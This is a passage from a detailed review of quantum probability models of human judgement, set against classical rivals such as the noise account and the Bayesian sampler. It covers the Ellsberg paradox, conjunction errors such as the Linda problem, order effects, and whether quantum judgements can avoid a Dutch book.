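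They reply to the charge of adding parameters by distinguishing a model designed for one result from a model derived from a general theory with rules for building such models. The framework also covers the conjunction fallacy, the disjunction effect and two thought experiments by Mark Machina that, they report, the main classical theories of ambiguity cannot explain. *Quantum Structures in Human Decision-making* (Sozzo, 2018) applies it to an Ellsberg problem with two urns. This breadth would be stronger evidence for the framework if its rules determined, before anyone looked at the choices, how the state changes.

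### A prediction without fitted parameters

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2016), in *The Ellsberg paradox*, criticise these models for their freedom. Jerome Busemeyer and Peter Bruza had applied La Mura's theory to the urn in 2012 with a parameter whose sign decides whether a person avoids or seeks ambiguity. One value of this parameter cannot make the same person do both, yet people typically seek ambiguity when the chance of winning is low and avoid it when the chance is moderate or high. The Brussels group, for its part, gives up the assumption that people treat colours they know nothing about as equally likely. al-Nowaihi and Dhami object that almost any theory can explain the paradox once it does that. They also quote Busemeyer and Bruza's own verdict that "these paradoxes do not point to any unique advantage for the quantum model".

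Their alternative has no adjustable parameters. It concerns two urns, one with known contents and the other with unknown contents, and it assumes that people picture the unknown urn in a very simple way. They imagine it holding two balls, each drawn at random from the known urn, where a draw produces a winning ball with probability p. The unknown urn may then hold two winners, a winner followed by a loser, a loser followed by a winner, or two losers. In classical probability, the chance of drawing a winner from it is

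p² × 1 + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p

so people should not care which urn they bet on.

In the quantum version, the four ways of filling the urn are perpendicular axes, with amplitudes p, √(p(1 − p)), √(p(1 − p)) and 1 − p. Drawing a winner rules out the urn with two losers, and Lüders' rule rescales the other three amplitudes. The model then calculates the probability of moving from the original state to this new one by way of each filling. Winner-then-loser and loser-then-winner leave the same balls in the urn, so the model adds the amplitudes of those two routes before squaring. The route through two winners leaves different contents, so the model adds its probability separately. The total is

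Q(p) = (5p³ − 8p² + 4p)/(2 − p)

al-Nowaihi and Dhami compare this with data from 666 people, collected by Stephen Dimmock and colleagues. The experimenters varied the known urn until each person liked the two urns equally. With ten colours and one of them winning, for instance, the known urn needed 22 winning balls in 100 on average, not 10.

| Classical chance of winning | Average chance that made the known urn equally good | Q(p) |
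|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.171 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.695 |

The formula gets the direction right in all three cases and comes very close in two. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also call the first difference statistically insignificant, but they divide it by the standard deviation between individuals (0.25). The appropriate measure for an average is its standard error, which is about 0.01 with 666 people, so the prediction is off by five standard errors. The formula also can't account for the large differences between people, since it gives everyone the same number.

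al-Nowaihi, Dhami and Wei (2018), in *Quantum Decision Theory and the Ellsberg Paradox*, tested the formula on 295 students in China, who put cash values on bets on both urns, and found that it agreed with the results. They then compared it with the source-dependent model, a classical theory in which people weight probabilities differently for the two urns. Three tests of forecasting accuracy found no significant difference. The classical model needs four fitted parameters for each person when it uses a standard weighting function, so matching it with none is a real point in favour of the formula.

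Although the formula has no parameters, its result still depends on the choice of which routes' amplitudes to add. At p = 0.5, adding all three would give 0.75 and adding none would give 0.25. The formula gives 0.417 because it adds exactly two. The five postulates of the judgement model also require the chances of drawing a winner and a loser to sum to 1, but here both are 0.417 when p is 0.5. al-Nowaihi and colleagues accept this and suggest it may be one reason the formula works.

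A better test would use other probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Q(p) rises only from 0.40 to 0.43 between them, so the formula predicts that people will hardly care whether four or six of ten colours win in the unknown urn. Both experiments used only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so they did not test this prediction. The formula also does not explain why ambiguity aversion is weaker when people see the urns separately, or why it disappears when nobody else will know what they chose, two earlier findings that al-Nowaihi and Dhami review.

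This model gives known gambles their ordinary expected utility, with no off-diagonal terms. It therefore does not assign a negative value to a free ticket, but it cannot explain the Allais paradox.

### Yukalov and Sornette's attraction factor

The physicist Vyacheslav Yukalov and the economist Didier Sornette aim for a theory that covers all of these choices. They call it quantum decision theory. Yukalov (2020), in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, interprets its probabilities as the share of people who choose each option. The theory splits this share into two parts:

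p = f + q

The utility factor f is the probability expected from the options' ordinary utilities. The attraction factor q is an interference term that stands for everything else, including feelings, biases and a dislike of uncertainty. Across all the options, the utility factors add up to 1 and the attraction factors add up to 0, so any probability that attraction adds to one option is taken from the others.

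For a single person q is unpredictable, but Yukalov and Sornette argue that across many people and choices its typical size is 1/4. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* derives this "quarter law" from the assumption that nothing is known about q except that it lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. If every value is equally likely, the positive half of the range contributes

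∫₀¹ q × ½ dq = 1/4

and the negative half contributes −1/4. That is not the same as the average size of q, which is 1/2 for an even spread over this range. A quarter is the average size if f is 1/2, because p has to stay between 0 and 1 and q can then only vary from −1/2 to 1/2. On either reading, the number comes from an assumption of ignorance and not from the geometry of state vectors.

The rule's best-known success is the disjunction effect. In the original two-stage gamble, the rate of playing again averaged 0.64 after a known win or loss. Not knowing the result makes playing again less attractive, so the rule predicts a rate of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, and the observed rate was 0.36. *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) makes the same calculation for the vacation problem, where 54% of students bought the holiday after passing an exam, 57% after failing and 32% without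 knowing the result. The implied attraction factor is −0.235.

These are predictions with nothing fitted, and they are close. Later experiments allow a broader check:

| Experiment | Average of the known conditions | Minus 0.25 | Observed when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Vacation, Tversky and Shafir | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Shafir and Tversky | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
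| Prisoner's dilemma, Li and Taplin | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gamble, Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Gamble, Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The rule fits the classic studies but fails badly on the largest test of the gamble, where the attraction factor is about zero for one question order and positive for the other. Yukalov and Sornette could answer that a quarter is only an average over many tasks, but then the close match with the 1992 figure is not strong evidence for the rule either.

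The rule has also done well on ordinary gambles. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) examined 224 decisions in which a certain and a risky option had equal utility factors, and found an attraction factor of −0.29 for the risky one. *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (2026) found an average size of 0.27 across 18 problems published by Kahneman and Tversky. But Kahneman and Tversky selected problems on which people depart strongly from expected utility, so the average partly reflects their selection. *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018) refines the rule by adjusting the typical size to how ambiguous a set of gambles is, so it does not treat a quarter as universal.

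Predicting a choice also requires the sign of q, but the quarter law gives only its size. For the disjunction effect, the sign comes from the assumption that people dislike uncertainty.

### Comparisons with prospect theory

Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between quantum decision theory and prospect theory in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*. They used data from 142 people who each chose one gamble from each of 91 pairs, then did so again in a later session. They fitted both theories to the first session and tested their predictions on the second.

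The classical model was cumulative prospect theory with a standard formula for random choice. The quantum model used the same model for its utility factor and added an attraction factor based on a function for aversion to large risks. It fitted the first session and predicted the second better than the classical model did, both for the group and for individuals, and the improvement in fit was significant after a penalty for the extra parameters. But the average improvement was small, and most of it came from gambles with large losses.

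Since the quantum model contains prospect theory, the comparison shows that prospect theory benefits from an extra term for large losses, but not that the term has to come from interference. The researchers did not calculate the term from amplitudes or angles, and they write that readers need no quantum theory to follow the paper. An economist could add the same term to prospect theory and get the same fit. *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory* (2021) notes that the term also leaves out the person's state of mind, which the attraction factor was supposed to capture.

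Kovalenko and colleagues also treat people's changes of mind between the sessions as support for their theory, because choice in that theory is inherently probabilistic. They used the share of people who chose each option in the first session to predict how many would switch. The prediction improved when they divided people into a majority group and a contrarian group in a ratio of three to one. Classical models with random choice make the same kind of prediction.

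## Rival explanations that keep classical probability

Someone whose beliefs obey every rule of classical probability could still give ratings that break those rules, if something distorts the beliefs as the person turns them into ratings. The 2011 quantum model instead changes the rules that the beliefs follow.

### Probability theory plus noise

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) assumes that people judge how likely an event is by recalling examples and counting the share in which it happened. For someone they have never met, such as Linda, they can imagine examples instead. They miscount each example with probability d, which is below one half, reading A as "not A" or the reverse.

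Suppose A is true in a share P of the examples. A person can count an example as A by reading a real one correctly, with probability (1 − d)P, or by misreading one of the others, with probability d(1 − P). The average estimate is therefore

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.14 for an event with a true probability of 0.05, and 0.82 for one with a true probability of 0.90. These random errors pull estimates towards one half because, when an event is rare, there are few examples of it to miss and many examples of other events to count by mistake.

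Conjunctions give people more chances to slip, so Costello and Watts add a little extra noise, Δd, for "and" and "or" statements. On average, the estimate for "A and B" then exceeds the estimate for B by

(1 − 2d)[P(A and B) − P(B)] + Δd[1 − 2P(A and B)]

The first part is never positive, but the second is positive whenever the conjunction has a probability below one half. Suppose d is 0.1, Δd is 0.05, and the true probabilities are 0.10 for B and 0.09 for "A and B". The average estimates are then 0.18 for B and 0.21 for "A and B", which is a conjunction error. Such errors are largest when B is unlikely and A is likely, because the conjunction is then almost as probable as B and both are far from one half.

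Individuals can make the error by chance even when the average estimates are in the right order. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, simulate people who use 25 examples for each estimate. With that many examples, the difference between a person's two estimates in the case above would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, much more than the average gap of 0.03.

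The account also predicts where the noise should cancel. By the addition formula,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If all four estimates are equally noisy, d is added twice and subtracted twice in this sum, so the average should still be zero. With the extra noise, the average becomes 2Δd[P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is small unless both events are likely or both are unlikely. Classical probability also requires P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) to be zero, but here d is added twice and subtracted only once, so the average should be clearly positive.

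For Morier and Borgida's Linda averages, the first sum is 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.13. Extra noise cannot explain all of this difference from zero. The ratings for "feminist" and "bank teller" add up to 1.09, so the ratings for "and" and "or" should add up to between 1.00 and 1.09, however noisy they are. They add up to 0.96. But with 64 responses per statement, the discrepancy could be chance. If ratings varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the first sum would be about 0.06.

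The size of the Linda error is also hard to explain with this model. On average, estimates for the "and" statement can exceed those for "bank teller" by at most Δd, so an excess of 0.10 requires Δd to be at least 0.10, the highest value Costello and colleagues allow in their simulations.

Their own data provide a better test of the cancellation. They report the average judgements of 66 people for nine pairs of weather events, and both sums can be calculated from these averages. The sum that should cancel averages −0.04 across the pairs and ranges from −0.11 to 0.06. The sum that should not cancel averages 0.26.

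This is an impressive result for a simple model, but other accounts can produce the same cancellation. Suppose people rate "A and B" and "A or B" by taking a weighted average of P(A) and P(B), giving the likelier event a weight of w for "and" and 1 − w for "or". The two ratings then add up to P(A) + P(B). Nilsson, Juslin and Winman argued in a 2016 commentary that heuristics can also produce such "surprisingly rational" estimates.

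### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, also assume that people recall or imagine examples, but that they count them correctly. The bias arises because people combine the examples with a prior, an expectation they held beforehand. This is sensible because a few examples are weak evidence. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut shy, and sees the coconut fall, should not conclude that it will fall every time.

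The prior is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With S successes in N examples, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. The average estimate over many samples is (NP + β)/(N + 2β), which is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). Eight examples and β = 1 give d = 0.1. To produce conjunction errors in the averages, Zhu and his co-authors assume that people use fewer examples for "and" and "or". Three examples would give d = 0.2.

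The two accounts therefore predict the same averages for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, including the sum that cancels. But they interpret the bias differently. In the sampler, it makes estimates from small samples more accurate but also incoherent. After one throw that hit the coconut and knocked it off, the sampler gives 2/3 for "hit", 2/3 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 for "hit but not knocked off", although the last two should add up to the first.

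Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic prior from how often English writers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and what probabilities readers attach to them. The best-fitting β was 0.27. With a prior this weak, samples must be as small as about two examples to produce a pull equivalent to d = 0.1.

The accounts differ on conditional probabilities and on how a person's answers vary. In two new experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler matched the average judgements better, but the account that better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many examples they assumed. The sampler can also explain why unpacking raises some judgements and lowers others, because mentioning a type of case can make examples easier or harder to find.

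Both accounts depend on people thinking up new examples for each judgement. If people reused one set of correctly counted examples, "A and B" could never have a higher count than B, and the sampler would produce no conjunction errors. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, call separate samples wasteful. They also object that the noise account pulls probability estimates towards one half even for clearly impossible events, such as a flying cat made of cheese being outside the house.

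They also argue, less convincingly, that the noise model cannot produce double conjunction errors. The formula allows such errors even in average answers if two unlikely events nearly always happen together, and random variation allows them in individual answers for any pair of events.

### Reporting support instead of probability

On the confirmation account of Tentori, Crupi and Russo, people may have coherent probabilities but answer a different question. They report how far the evidence supports the added detail. For Linda, this is the amount by which the story raises the probability that a bank teller is a feminist:

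P(feminist given bank teller and story) − P(feminist given bank teller)

Suppose 20% of bank tellers are feminists, but 60% of those who fit Linda's description are. The description then raises the probability that a bank teller is a feminist by 40 percentage points. It does not change the probability that a bank teller owns black shoes, so the account predicts fewer conjunction errors when the added detail is owning black shoes.

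The other half of the statement can also provide the support. A fall in teenage smoking would be evidence that the cigarette tax had risen, which could explain why people preferred to bet on both happening.

The noise account has trouble explaining the violinist experiment, in which music lessons caused more errors than owning an umbrella. With B fixed, its formula gives a higher average rating to the conjunction that is truly more probable, so owning an umbrella should cause more errors. Costello and colleagues reply that the noise model can reproduce the finding for certain values of d and Δd, but they concede that this is not very convincing without a reason to expect those values.

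The confirmation account explains a narrower range of findings, however. Huang and colleagues find it difficult to extend to disjunctions and conditional probabilities. It also explains little in the game with coloured chips, because one player's chips are no evidence about the other's. Confirmation probably contributes to the Linda error, but it can't be the only source of conjunction errors.

### Four experiments against the 2011 model

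Costello and colleagues compared the noise account directly with the 2011 quantum model. In their first experiment, 83 students in Dublin judged 12 pairs of weather events. About half gave probabilities, and the rest estimated how many days out of 100 would have such weather. The wording made little difference. These five pairs show the range of results:

| Pair | Each alone | "And" | People making the error |
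|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, sleety | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Cold, windy | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.64 | 40% |
| Frosty, thundery | 0.31, 0.17 | 0.19 | 51% |
| Cold, sunny | 0.74, 0.39 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Cloudy, sleety | 0.75, 0.24 | 0.37 | 66% |

People in Ireland have often experienced days that are both cold and windy, so by the quantum model's criteria the questions should be compatible and conjunction errors rare. To check this, the researchers used the rule that people consider the likelier event first. They compared the conjunction ratings of people who thought one event likelier with those of people who thought the other likelier. The ratings differed significantly for only one pair, sunny and sleety, which had the lowest error rate.

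The high error rates for familiar events are a real problem for the quantum model. The check is weak, though, because the two groups also held different beliefs about the weather, and a non-significant difference does not show that the questions are compatible. The error rate also closely followed the gap between the average ratings of the conjunction and the less likely event (correlation 0.93). The researchers stress this result, but almost any account would predict it, since most people will usually have given the higher rating to the statement with the higher average.

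The weather sums above come from the second experiment. Costello and colleagues argue that they cannot all be positive under the quantum model. If people always consider A first, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to exactly P(A), so the sum for A is zero. The corresponding sum for B can differ from zero because of interference, but another sum containing P(B) must then differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the data, every sum was positive for every pair.

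This argument assumes that people consider the two events in the same order in every conjunction. In the 2011 model, the order can differ between conjunctions when neither event causes the other. In the planar example, people would start with "feminist" for "feminist and bank teller", but with "not a bank teller" for "feminist and not a bank teller". The two conjunctions then have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.57, which add up to 0.88, or 0.13 more than the 0.75 for "feminist". The probabilities of all four combinations of the two answers add up to 1.43. Positive sums are therefore less damaging to the 2011 model than they appear, as long as the order can change.

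The third experiment closes this gap by using events with a causal order. Nineteen students judged five sets of statements, such as whether the Irish government would raise cigarette taxes in October 2014 and whether smoking would fall significantly in 2015. Busemeyer and colleagues had used nearly the same example to illustrate their rule that people consider the cause first. With the order fixed, the quantum model requires the probabilities of the four combinations to add up to 1. The students' judgements added up to 1.63 for the cigarette tax and to about 1.75 on average.

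The model also implies that people should not systematically rate a conjunction above the cause. Yet the error rate was 34% relative to the cause, not significantly different from the 30% relative to the effect. The sample was small and some of the causal links were weak, such as the one between Germany reaching the final of one football tournament and reaching the final of the next. But chance can hardly explain why the probabilities of four mutually exclusive possibilities added up to 1.75.

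The fourth experiment used the more traditional ranking task. Of 100 Americans recruited online, 85 passed an attention check. They ranked statements in six short scenarios. One scenario was about Jerry, a 60-year-old electrician who had won $10 million in the lottery and might retire within five years. Overall, 18% of rankings put the conjunction above the cause and 13% put it above the effect. Where people had rated the first event a strong cause of the second, both figures were 17%.

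A defender of the quantum model could attribute rates this low to random mistakes, which the 2011 model also allows. Costello and colleagues accept that such an extension is possible, but doubt that it could remove the difference between cause and effect that interference should create.

The noise model correctly predicts the direction of all these results, but not always their size. It predicts that the sum of the ratings for the four combinations will exceed 1 by 2(d + Δd). An excess of 0.75 would mean that people misread about 38% of examples when judging conjunctions. Even the weather sums suggest a rate of about 25%. Under the model, the average rating for a conjunction cannot be lower than the noise rate, but "sunny and sleety" averaged 0.18 in the first experiment.

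Costello and colleagues themselves consider 25% unreasonably high. They point out that a few large values raise the average, and that the most common value is near 0.1. But the formula applies to averages, so the discrepancy remains. When they simulated noisy people with d no higher than 0.25 and Δd no higher than 0.1, the average was 0.19. The simulated error rates differed from the real ones by about 7 percentage points.

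### Adding a response process to quantum beliefs

Huang and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the 2011 model, accept that it is incomplete and cannot explain some of these sums. Their quantum sequential sampler keeps the quantum representation of beliefs and adds a process that turns beliefs into ratings.

The process is a Markov model with 101 states, one for each rating from 0 to 100. It begins with a spread of ratings centred on 50, and the rating then moves up or down in small steps. The belief P sets the balance between upward and downward steps, and a parameter α sets how strongly P affects them. Another parameter, b, adds a general tendency to move up or down. Ignoring what happens at the ends of the scale, and putting ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating is roughly

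1/2 + 2αP + b − α

If we write d for 1/2 − α, this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d + b, which is the noise formula plus a constant bias b. A positive b raises every rating, so people's ratings for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + 2b.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 1,451 Americans online shortly before the 2020 presidential election and kept 1,162 after excluding suspected bots and people who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. Each person made 78 judgements about whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. One group judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the other judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single states, conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities.

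About 59% of conjunction ratings were errors, and 37% were double errors. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer errors. Ratings for complementary outcomes, such as Biden winning Ohio and Trump winning Ohio, added up to about 1.2. The noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the 2011 model all predict that these sums will average 1, so only the new model, with its bias b, can explain this result.

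The 37% rate of double errors might partly reflect inattention, since someone who moved the slider at random would give the conjunction the highest of the three ratings about one time in three. Earlier weather studies did not find that complementary ratings summed to more than 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the election itself may explain the excess in these data, since a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan but be reluctant to give Trump a low rating.

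The researchers fitted each model separately to each person's 78 ratings. They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln 78

L is the probability that the model assigns to the ratings, and k is its number of parameters. Each parameter adds 4.36 points to the total, and lower totals are better. The last two columns give −2 ln L, averaged over people, for predictions of the conjunctions by models fitted without them, and of the disjunctions by models fitted without those.

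| Model | Parameters | BIC | Predicting "and" | Predicting "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0 | 718.4 | | |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Sequential sampler, classical beliefs | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Sequential sampler, quantum beliefs | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |

The quantum version outperforms the Bayesian sampler by 46.4 points. The version with classical beliefs outperforms the sampler by 44.6 points, so about 96% of the advantage comes from the response process, not from quantum probability. Interference adds the remaining 1.8 points after the penalty for its parameter.

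Averages can hide differences between people. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, compared with about 58 expected by chance. Under a much stricter criterion, it did so for 95. The quantum version also predicted the missing conjunctions better than the classical version for 58% of participants, and the missing disjunctions for 60%. Some people's ratings therefore depart consistently from the classical version.

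That version is restricted, though, because it treats all statements alike. It can produce conjunction errors only through random variation, not in the averages. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler avoid this limit by assuming that judgements of conjunctions are noisier. Adding one parameter for this extra noise would give the classical sequential sampler ten parameters, as many as the quantum version, but Huang and colleagues did not test such a model.

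They also had to alter the Bayesian sampler. The original allows only a few answers, such as nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 when N is 8 and β is 1, and gives any other rating a probability of zero. The altered version instead reports a random draw from the person's updated beliefs. After four successes in eight examples, such draws have a standard deviation of 0.15 around the original answer of 0.50. This makes the model usable for slider ratings, but the large gap in the table partly reflects how well the altered version describes the spread of answers. On Zhu and colleagues' weather data, the two models were nearly equal, with a total BIC of 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum model.

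### Which findings separate the accounts

Conjunction and disjunction errors alone cannot show whether beliefs are classical or quantum. Pothos writes in *The Quantum Sequential Sampler* that both kinds of model are generally considered good explanations of many of the classic findings. Both predict that errors grow with the gap between the two events. Ratings of complementary events that add up to more than 1 cannot distinguish the models either, because they conflict with both classical and quantum beliefs and must come from how people respond.

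The sum that cancels under the noise model is more informative. In the 2011 model, when people start with feminism for "and" and with the job for "or", P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) works out as an order effect:

P(feminist, then not a bank teller) − P(not a bank teller, then feminist)

The sum is −0.13 in the planar example. The model can also fit the 0.13 in Morier and Borgida's averages, but it gives no reason for the sum to be zero. In the election data, as in the weather data, the sum did not depart systematically from zero, even though nearly all the other sums did. A constant response bias also cancels in this sum, so these results favour classical beliefs, at least on average. Interference could still be present if it is small or differs in sign between people.

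Order effects between separate questions count against the noise model, which treats each judgement as independent and so predicts no such effects. Costello and colleagues suggest that examples used for one answer might come to mind more easily for the next. This could produce order effects, but nobody has shown that it leads to the QQ equality. The quantum model predicted that equality, and some repeat-choice models also satisfy it.

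Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between "A and B" and "B and A". They take this as indirect support for the assumption that people consider the likelier event first regardless of word order, but a classical model predicts the same result. They also cite a 2018 study by Yearsley and Trueblood that found both large order effects and conjunction errors in judgements about Trump and Hillary Clinton winning particular states. The 2011 model requires this combination, but the weather experiments found frequent conjunction errors with little sign of incompatibility. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may treat familiar questions about the weather more classically than questions about elections.

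Some results are a problem for both families. The noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the quantum sequential sampler all assume a bias towards one half, but in some experiments people's estimates moved towards a different value. Tee, Sundh and colleagues point out this mismatch in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* and investigate it in five experiments. The Bayesian sampler could produce this shift with a prior that favours a value other than one half. With equally large samples, the sum from the addition formula would still average zero, but if people used the same prior for an event and its opposite, the two ratings would no longer add up to 1 on average.

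## Whether order-dependent judgements can be rational

Allais defended his own choices as reasonable for a prudent person, and some quantum modellers have asked whether the conjunction error deserves a similar defence. The main objection is that someone whose probabilities break the classical rules will accept bets that lose money whatever happens.

### A sure loss on Linda

The argument, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event probability p should be willing to buy or sell, for £p, a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs.

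In the two-dimensional example, "feminist and bank teller" had probability 0.31 and "bank teller" had 0.03. A person with those beliefs would buy a ticket on the first for 31p and sell one on the second for 3p:

| Linda is | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | Result after prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | Collects £1 | Pays £1 | Loses £0.28 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | Collects nothing | Pays £1 | Loses £1.28 |
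| Not a bank teller | Collects nothing | Pays nothing | Loses £0.28 |

Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The same reasoning supports the additivity axiom. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and someone prices a ticket on A at p, a ticket on B at q and a ticket on "A or B" at r. If they buy the first two tickets and sell the third, the payouts always cancel and they are left with r − p − q. If this amount is negative, they lose for certain, and if it is positive, they lose for certain by making the opposite bets. They can rule out both losses only by setting r = p + q.

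Pothos and Busemeyer objected in 2013 that the Dutch book argument assumes people value bets only by the money involved. Someone who dislikes risk can obey classical probability and still accept a losing set of bets. Risk aversion matters little, though, when the stakes are pennies. In *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* (2021), Pothos, Waddup and colleagues accept the argument for small, equivalent stakes.

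### How quantum probabilities can avoid the loss

Quantum probabilities follow from consistent axioms, but that alone does not make them rational. The 2021 paper gives the example of someone who answers "yes" to every question. Each answer is correct by that person's rule, but hardly rational. Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues therefore tried to show, in *The rational status of quantum cognition* (2017), that quantum probabilities pass the sure-loss test.

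Quantum probabilities provably avoid a sure loss for someone who bets on them, as long as the questions come in one fixed order. Squared lengths are never negative, the whole space has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers add up. Lüders' rule also gives a safe price for a bet that applies only if an earlier answer was "yes". In the example with the feminism question first, the four possible pairs of answers have probabilities of 0.310, 0.440, 0.147 and 0.103. These add up to 1, so no combination of bets at these probabilities guarantees a loss.

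The losing bet on Linda combines prices from two situations. The 0.31 comes from considering feminism first, and the 0.03 from considering the job alone. On the quantum account, incompatible questions have no joint probability, so the two prices don't have to fit one. Pothos and colleagues treat "bank teller" asked alone and "bank teller" asked in the context of feminism as two statements, so the first can be false while the second is true. The loss is therefore no longer certain, because in that case the person collects £1 on the ticket they bought, pays nothing on the one they sold, and gains 72p.

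Classical probability also permits this, because it allows one event to be more probable than a different one. The 2017 paper accepts that the two theories agree about when the conjunction error is rational. But it argues that quantum theory has an advantage because the angles between the axes determine how the two statements are related, whereas a classical modeller usually distinguishes the statements only after seeing the data.

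In the 2011 judgement model, however, the order varies, because the model assumes that people start each conjunction with its likelier part. This makes the probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1.43, so someone who bought a ticket on each would pay £1.43 and collect £1. Avoiding this loss would require the model to have a separate version of each statement for each order.

### When a question changes the facts

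Separate versions make sense when asking the first question changes what the second one is about. Pothos and colleagues give the example of an electron whose spin points up. A vertical measurement will never find it pointing down. But if a physicist measures the horizontal spin first, the result is "right" half the time, and a vertical measurement then gives "down" half the time. "Right, then down" therefore has probability 1/4, although "down" alone has probability 0. Someone can safely bet according to these probabilities because the horizontal measurement changes the electron.

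Their everyday example is a baby, Eve, who sleeps on her front 90% of the time but wakes and moves around when her parents check on her. If nobody checks at 10pm, the chance that she is on her back at 11pm is 10%. If a check leaves her on her back half the time, the chance that her parents find her on her front at 10pm and on her back at 11pm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. A parent who gives both figures is right, and a classical model also gives both if it includes whether anyone checked.

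Thinking about feminism does not change Linda's job, although it changes a person's view of her. The psychologist Steven Sloman told the researchers who developed this defence that some equivalent of a public register could settle whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist. They agree, and classify the Linda judgement, the most famous example of the conjunction fallacy, as an error that their defence does not cover. They think people wrongly treat the questions as dependent on context, perhaps by analogy with questions that are. They say the same about the Scandinavian with blond hair and blue eyes. The 2021 paper also concludes that the Linda judgement is "still irrational".

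They do apply it to statements whose meaning changes. In one of their examples, "Bubbles" is both a pet fish's name and a grandfather's nickname. "Bubbles will have a heart attack" is unlikely if it is about the fish, but "Bubbles will go to the supermarket and have a heart attack" is clearly about the grandfather and may be more likely. Judging the second statement more likely is reasonable, but the two statements are about different individuals, so nobody has rated a conjunction above one of its own parts.

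The 2017 paper also tested whether context changes how people judge the statement that Linda is a bank teller. About 300 people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, with the question on a screen of its own. Another 300 answered it on a screen that also asked about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The researchers compared logarithms of the estimates because most were low and a few were very high. Converted back, the averages were about 9 in 100 when the question appeared alone and 11 in 100 when it shared a screen (p = 0.043).

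This is weak evidence of a change in meaning, since a high estimate for feminists could raise the next estimate, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. Their interpretation also creates a problem for the defence. If sharing a screen puts "bank teller" in the context of feminism, the same should have happened for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who compared the two statements side by side. Both statements would then refer to the same kind of bank teller, so the conjunction could not be more probable. In the two-dimensional example, "bank teller" has a probability of 0.46 when the question about feminism comes first, above the 0.31 for the conjunction.

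The sure-loss argument applies less readily to order effects. People may form an opinion of Clinton only when a pollster asks, so an answer that depends on the previous question need not be a mistake. The physicians' estimates of the probability of a urinary infection are harder to defend. They averaged 51% or 59% on the same evidence, depending on its order. No physician had to hold both estimates at once, so none was exposed to a sure loss. But the order did not affect whether the patient was infected, and at most one of the two averages can match the true rate among such patients.

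### Whether separate viewpoints save enough effort

Pothos and Busemeyer also argued that full classical coherence is too demanding for people, because it requires a probability for every combination of everything they might consider. They suggested that when this is impossible, quantum inference may be the best practical form of rationality. In the 2011 paper's toy example, separate viewpoints on feminism and work take 8 dimensions, while combining every feature takes 64. A third viewpoint of the same size would raise the 64 to 512 and leave the 8 unchanged.

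Counting only dimensions exaggerates the quantum model's saving, because a person also has to know how the viewpoints are related. With real amplitudes, the state vector takes 7 independent numbers and a general rotation between two sets of axes takes 28, for a total of 35, compared with 63 for the classical probabilities. With complex amplitudes and no restriction on the change of axes, the quantum model also takes 63. The advantage is clearer with three viewpoints, where the quantum model takes 63 numbers with real amplitudes or 119 with complex ones, and the classical model takes 511.

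A classical reasoner can also take a shortcut by treating the two sets of features as independent, which requires only 14 numbers. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that features are often not independent, so this assumption leads to errors. That is true, but the quantum shortcut also leads to errors, including the sure loss in the Linda problem. Treating Linda's politics and job as independent gives the conjunction a probability of 0.75 × 0.03 ≈ 0.02, which may be inaccurate but is coherent.

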